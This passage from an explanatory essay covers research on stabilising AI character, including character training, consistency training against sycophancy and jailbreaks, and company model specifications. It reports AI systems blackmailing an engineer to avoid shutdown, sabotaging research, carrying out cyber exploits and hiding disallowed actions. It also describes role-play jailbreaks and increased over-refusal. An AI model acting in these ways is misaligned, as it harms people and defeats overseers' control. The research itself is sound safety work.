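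A fall from 45% to 9% is a change of only 2.1 in log odds. An example that triples the odds adds 1.1, so two such examples in a prompt would undo it. This comparison is loose, because the percentages are averages over thousands of questions and not the probability of one persona. But each question was asked with no contrary conversation before it, so the experiment measured the models' starting point and not how well it withstands a contrary prompt. In a separate test, the good documents did not protect the models against emergent misalignment from later fine-tuning.

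The better starting point may not survive heavier post-training either. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports training another model on the same documents. The documents about badly behaved AIs made the model less aligned in situations like those they described, but the effect tended to disappear after post-training for reasoning. On more realistic chat and agent tests, it made little difference whether the model had been trained on documents about good or bad AI behavior. Tice and colleagues had used simpler post-training, without reinforcement learning.

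### Moving a character from the prompt into the weights

Character training starts from a finished assistant. Anthropic and OpenAI had used forms of it without publishing the full details, and Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, released the first open version. They gave three small models eleven characters, including a sarcastic, a loving and a malicious one, in four steps:

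1. The researchers write a "constitution" of about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter".
2. A larger model answers a set of prompts with the constitution in its system prompt. The small model answers the same prompts without it.
3. Direct preference optimization trains the small model to favour the larger model's answers over its own.
4. The small model, now partly in character, writes 10,000 reflections on itself and 2,000 conversations with itself, and the researchers fine-tune it on these.

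A system prompt is one piece of evidence among many, and this procedure is meant to turn it into a prior. To test this, Maiya and colleagues told the models to drop any role-play and answer as their real selves. A classifier then predicted which of the eleven characters had written each reply. Models given their character only by a system prompt often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. Steering preserved the character well in two of the models but poorly in Qwen2.5 7B. Character training was the most robust on average.

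In a second test, the original model answered a question in its usual manner, and the trained model then had to respond to "Tell me more". The context therefore contained one answer that was out of character. The classifier's score for recognizing the intended character, where 1 is perfect, was higher after the fourth training step than after the third. It rose from 0.79 to 0.95 in Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.66 to 0.86 in Qwen, and from 0.84 to 0.95 in Gemma 3 4B. The fourth step also meant more training, so we can't tell whether writing about oneself helps more than other extra training would.

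One contrary turn is too few to distinguish a stronger prior from a lower weight on evidence from the prompt. If the log odds of the intended character start at 3 and the turn subtracts 1, they end at 2. They also end at 2 if they start at 2.5 and the turn subtracts 0.5. After ten such turns, they would be at −7 in the first case and −2.5 in the second.

The classifier may also have recognized little more than tone of voice. When asked where to buy steroids, Llama refused in a casual, poetic or protective manner, depending on its training. But another test suggests a broader change. The researchers let the models choose which of two traits from a list of about 150 to display, and inferred their preferences from 25,000 replies. After training, the models also avoided traits opposed to those in the constitution, although it listed only desirable ones. The average correlation between the three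 models' trait rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the loving character.

### Training on reasons

In one fictional scenario, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) traced this mainly to a gap in safety training, which was almost entirely chat. They think that when the model acted alone with tools, it treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in such stories do. In a related scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research much more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. Changing the name weakened the trained character, though the model often misbehaved under its own name too.

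The obvious remedy was to train the model on similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well. Kutasov and colleagues compared several versions of this, and measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 took the bait in three kinds of scenario:

| Training data | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| The AI faces a similar dilemma and behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more reasoning about its values | 30 million | about 3% |
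| A larger set with such reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| A user faces a dilemma and the AI gives careful advice | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data worked as well as the largest set of dilemmas, which had 28 times as much text, even though the AI in the advice data was never tempted to do anything. It also generalized better. The model trained on advice had the best overall score in a broader automated audit, while training on the dilemmas didn't improve the model's results. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of its values, the rate rose from about 1% to 19%.

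This result makes sense if training is evidence about character. A principled assistant would turn down a chance to blackmail someone, but so would one that hadn't noticed the chance or one that feared getting caught. A refusal does little to distinguish these characters unless it comes with good reasons. But a simpler explanation may be that the training taught the model to write out the ethical considerations before it acts, and that this text then influences the action. Researchers could check by preventing the model from writing anything before it acts. If the improvement disappeared, it would have come from the habit of deliberating and not from a change in character.

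Kutasov and colleagues also trained base models on documents about Claude's values and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. None of the stories were specifically about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. After a little chat training, the best combination reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefit persisted through reinforcement learning, which seems to contradict OpenAI's result, but this reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, so it was a milder test than training for reasoning.

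After this training, models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. The difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. A model evidently has to learn both what Claude is like and that it is Claude, and documents may teach the first more easily. If so, a prompt could still change a model's character without changing what it has learned about Claude.

### Training a model to ignore part of its context

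Kutasov and colleagues also added descriptions of tools and more elaborate system prompts to their reinforcement learning chats, which mostly contained harmful requests. Behaviour in the blackmail-type scenarios improved faster with these additions, even though the tools were never useful. This may be because the model learned not to treat the presence of tools as a sign that it should behave differently.

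One direct approach is consistency training. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) took a question such as "What is 2 + 2?" and made a second version in which the user says they prefer a wrong answer. They recorded the model's reply to the plain question, then trained it to give the same reply to the second version. If the training succeeds completely, the user's opinion has no effect on the reply, which means that kind of context has a weight of zero in the formula.

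Another version of the method works on activations. It penalizes the model by

average over layers and tokens of ‖h(prompt with the cue) − h₀(plain prompt)‖²

Here h is an activation in the model being trained, and h₀ is the corresponding activation before training. Both are taken at the closing tokens that the two prompts share. If h were (5, 2) and h₀ were (3, 1), the penalty would be 2² + 1² = 5. The researchers first checked that this could work by copying the plain prompt's activations into a run with the cue. With this change, Gemma 2 2B avoided agreeing with the user's wrong answer 86% of the time, up from 49%. When the model was trained to produce such activations itself, the rate reached only 64%.

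For jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, Irpan and colleagues used harmful requests that the model refused when they stood alone but answered when they came inside a role-play or some other disguise. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| What the training kept consistent | Successful jailbreaks | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 38.1% | 88.3% |
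| Replies | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| Both | 6.6% | 75.7% |

On one of the two sets of jailbreaks, training on replies reduced successful attacks from 67.8% to 2.9%, but it also made the model refuse more harmless requests. Those requests were all chosen because they resemble harmful ones, so ordinary users would see far fewer refusals than the table shows.

Training a smaller model on replies made its replies depend less on the cue, even though its activations with and without the cue became less alike. A model could therefore infer which persona a prompt suggests without adopting it. This is useful for anyone who wants stable behaviour, but consistent answers aren't evidence that a model has stopped making inferences about character.

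Consistency training also requires deciding which context the model should ignore. When a user asks an arithmetic question, the model should ignore their preference for a wrong answer, but it should still take into account that they are a beginner when it explains the right one. Irpan and colleagues warn that their method could make a model ignore too much, or make it consistently unsafe if its reply to the plain prompt was bad. They also tested each disguise as a single prompt. Earlier training on many-shot prompts left the slope unchanged, so it is worth checking whether consistency training changes it.

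The same method could teach a model not to treat quoted or requested text as evidence about itself. The model would learn to give the same answer to a neutral question whether the question appeared alone or after a villain's speech that the user had asked for. The harmful documents used by Liu and colleagues, which affected Gemini only when the prompt contained a cue to continue them, could test this. Inoculation prompting does something similar for training data by making bad answers look requested. Preventative steering also protects the character during training, and activation capping limits how far a prompt can move it afterwards.

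### Does character training generalize?

Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, another team at the same company gave a less encouraging assessment. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. In explaining the team's new priorities, Lindsey also mentions that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems, and have tried to cover up disallowed actions.

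This is a judgement in a statement of research plans, not an experimental result, but it comes from people who investigate such incidents, and it concerns much newer models. It is also compatible with what Kutasov and colleagues found. Training on their least successful data had this same weakness, and the models trained on their most successful data passed tests made up of three kinds of fictional scenario and an automated audit. The researchers say they can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations they didn't test.

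If Lindsey is right, the formula needs a different B for each kind of context. A model might have a very strong prior in favour of honesty when it chats and a much weaker one when it works alone on a server. Strengthening the first wouldn't necessarily strengthen the second, and a test in chat would be misleading about both.

### The cost of stability

Novelists want convincing villains, companies want assistants with their own names and manners, and teachers may want a tutor stricter than the default. All of these uses depend on the model responding to its context.

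Suppose a model is gentle by default, so that a strict character has log odds of −3, and a teacher's system prompt adds 4. The total is 1, and the model is strict 73% of the time. If training had doubled the prior against strictness, the total would be −6 + 4 = −2, and the model would be strict 12% of the time. If training had instead halved the weight of all context, the total would be −3 + 2 = −1, and the model would be strict 27% of the time. With the same two changes, an unwanted persona needed four times as many examples, so broad protection against attackers also makes the model less obedient to the teacher.

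Training could teach the model to give different weight to different sources. The teacher's instruction would keep its full weight, while a document retrieved from the web would have none. This isn't sufficient, because a developer who is entitled to give instructions might ask for something harmful. Training could also let the prompt change the model's manner but not its values.

A few examples suggest this is possible. One jailbreak told Gemini to play a boastful expert who can't refuse a challenge, then asked how to obtain an ingredient of an illegal drug. Given prompts like this, Gemini sometimes refused outright and sometimes played along without giving useful information. Irpan and colleagues saw it play along in this way more often after training on activations than after training on outputs.

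If a model adapts by inferring a person, it may have trouble changing how it speaks without also changing the advice it gives. Cruel speech and cruel advice tend to come from the same people, so a request for one could also produce the other. An actor, by contrast, can deliver a cruel line without becoming less kind. Role-play of this kind is a rival explanation for the results of many experiments on character, but it is also what developers should want: the model recognizes which character a user is asking for without treating the request as evidence about its own.

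### What Anthropic and OpenAI want to keep fixed

Both companies publish a description of how their models should behave, and each draws the line between character and adaptation in a different place.

Anthropic released a new 20,000-word constitution for Claude in January 2026. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* says the document describes Claude's values and behaviour and "the kind of entity we would like Claude to be". Anthropic uses it in both supervised learning and reinforcement learning, as Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell discuss in *Scaling Laws* (2026). The company wants Claude to have a recognizable character and lasting values that it applies with judgement as situations change. Anthropic also admits that Claude's outputs might not always live up to the document.

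In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec around five core values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). OpenAI sets firm boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both sets of limits. Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation, and much of what the model does should therefore vary with what people ask for. OpenAI also dropped most of its detailed rules about style.

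The difference is partly about whose goals the model should have. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, written before the revision, says that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal and not one that models should pursue autonomously. OpenAI wanted its models to follow a chain of command, even when some people would disagree with the result. So in principle, a developer's instruction has a large and legitimate effect on an OpenAI model, as long as it stays within the boundaries. But the two approaches also have a good deal in common. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says it wants models to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. Getting Claude to do the same is a main purpose of its constitution.

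The new Model Spec includes a section called "consider context carefully". Newsroom America reports that the section explains how conversations, memories and other context should inform the model's understanding of people's intentions and preferences. This treats context as evidence about the user. A model that followed the section perfectly could learn from a long, bitter conversation that the user is unhappy, without becoming bitter itself.

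A written specification can shape character only if its examples distinguish the intended character from others. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new version's added examples have overdetermined answers. If nearly any sensible assistant would answer the same way, the example gives little evidence about which assistant OpenAI wants. Kutasov and colleagues instead built their advice data from difficult and ambiguous cases.

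### Measuring how much context a change takes

Most tests of a trained character use one prompt and record whether the character survives. A better measure would be the amount of context needed to change it. Camassa and Shiller did something like this for instructions by counting contrary turns, and the same approach could work for a trained character:

1. Researchers choose a disposition, such as honesty in a task where lying would pay, and prepare examples of a ruthless character that contain no lies.
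2. The model under test writes these examples itself, under a system prompt that the researchers then remove. Otherwise it might recognize them as someone else's work and discount them.
3. The researchers place between zero and several hundred examples in the model's earlier turns and measure the probability of an honest action after each number.
4. They fit B, γ and α to the shorter prompts and check whether the formula predicts the results for the longer ones.
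5. They repeat the test with the same text as quoted documents and as fiction that the user asked for.
6. They also measure how many examples it takes to change something harmless, such as how formal the model is.

The last step is there because a model that ignored its context would do very well on the others. Here are invented results for one model before training and after each of four kinds of training, again with α at 0.5:

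| Examples needed for a switch | Ruthless earlier turns | Ruthless fiction on request | Change in formality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25 | 36 | 4 |
| B doubled for every trait | 100 | 144 | 16 |
| γ halved for all context | 100 | 144 | 16 |
| Requested text no longer counts | 25 | no switch | 4 |
| B doubled for honesty only | 100 | 144 | 4 |

The second and third rows are identical, so the researchers would also need the probabilities at zero examples to tell a stronger prior from a lower weight. Developers should aim for the last two rows, ideally together.

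Such a test should cover work with tools as well as chat, given Lindsey's warning about narrow contexts, and it should use situations the model hasn't read about. Kutasov and colleagues chose models whose pretraining had ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario. The test should also measure recovery, for instance by counting how many ordinary turns it takes for the model's answers to return to normal after the user ends a role-play.

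No finite test can show that a kind of context has a weight of exactly zero, but it can set an upper limit on that weight. Suppose that 400 examples change the log odds by less than 0.2. If α is 0.5, γ must be below 0.01, because the square root of 400 is 20. A persona that starts at log odds of −5 would then need more than 250,000 examples to become more likely than not, if the formula still holds for prompts that long.
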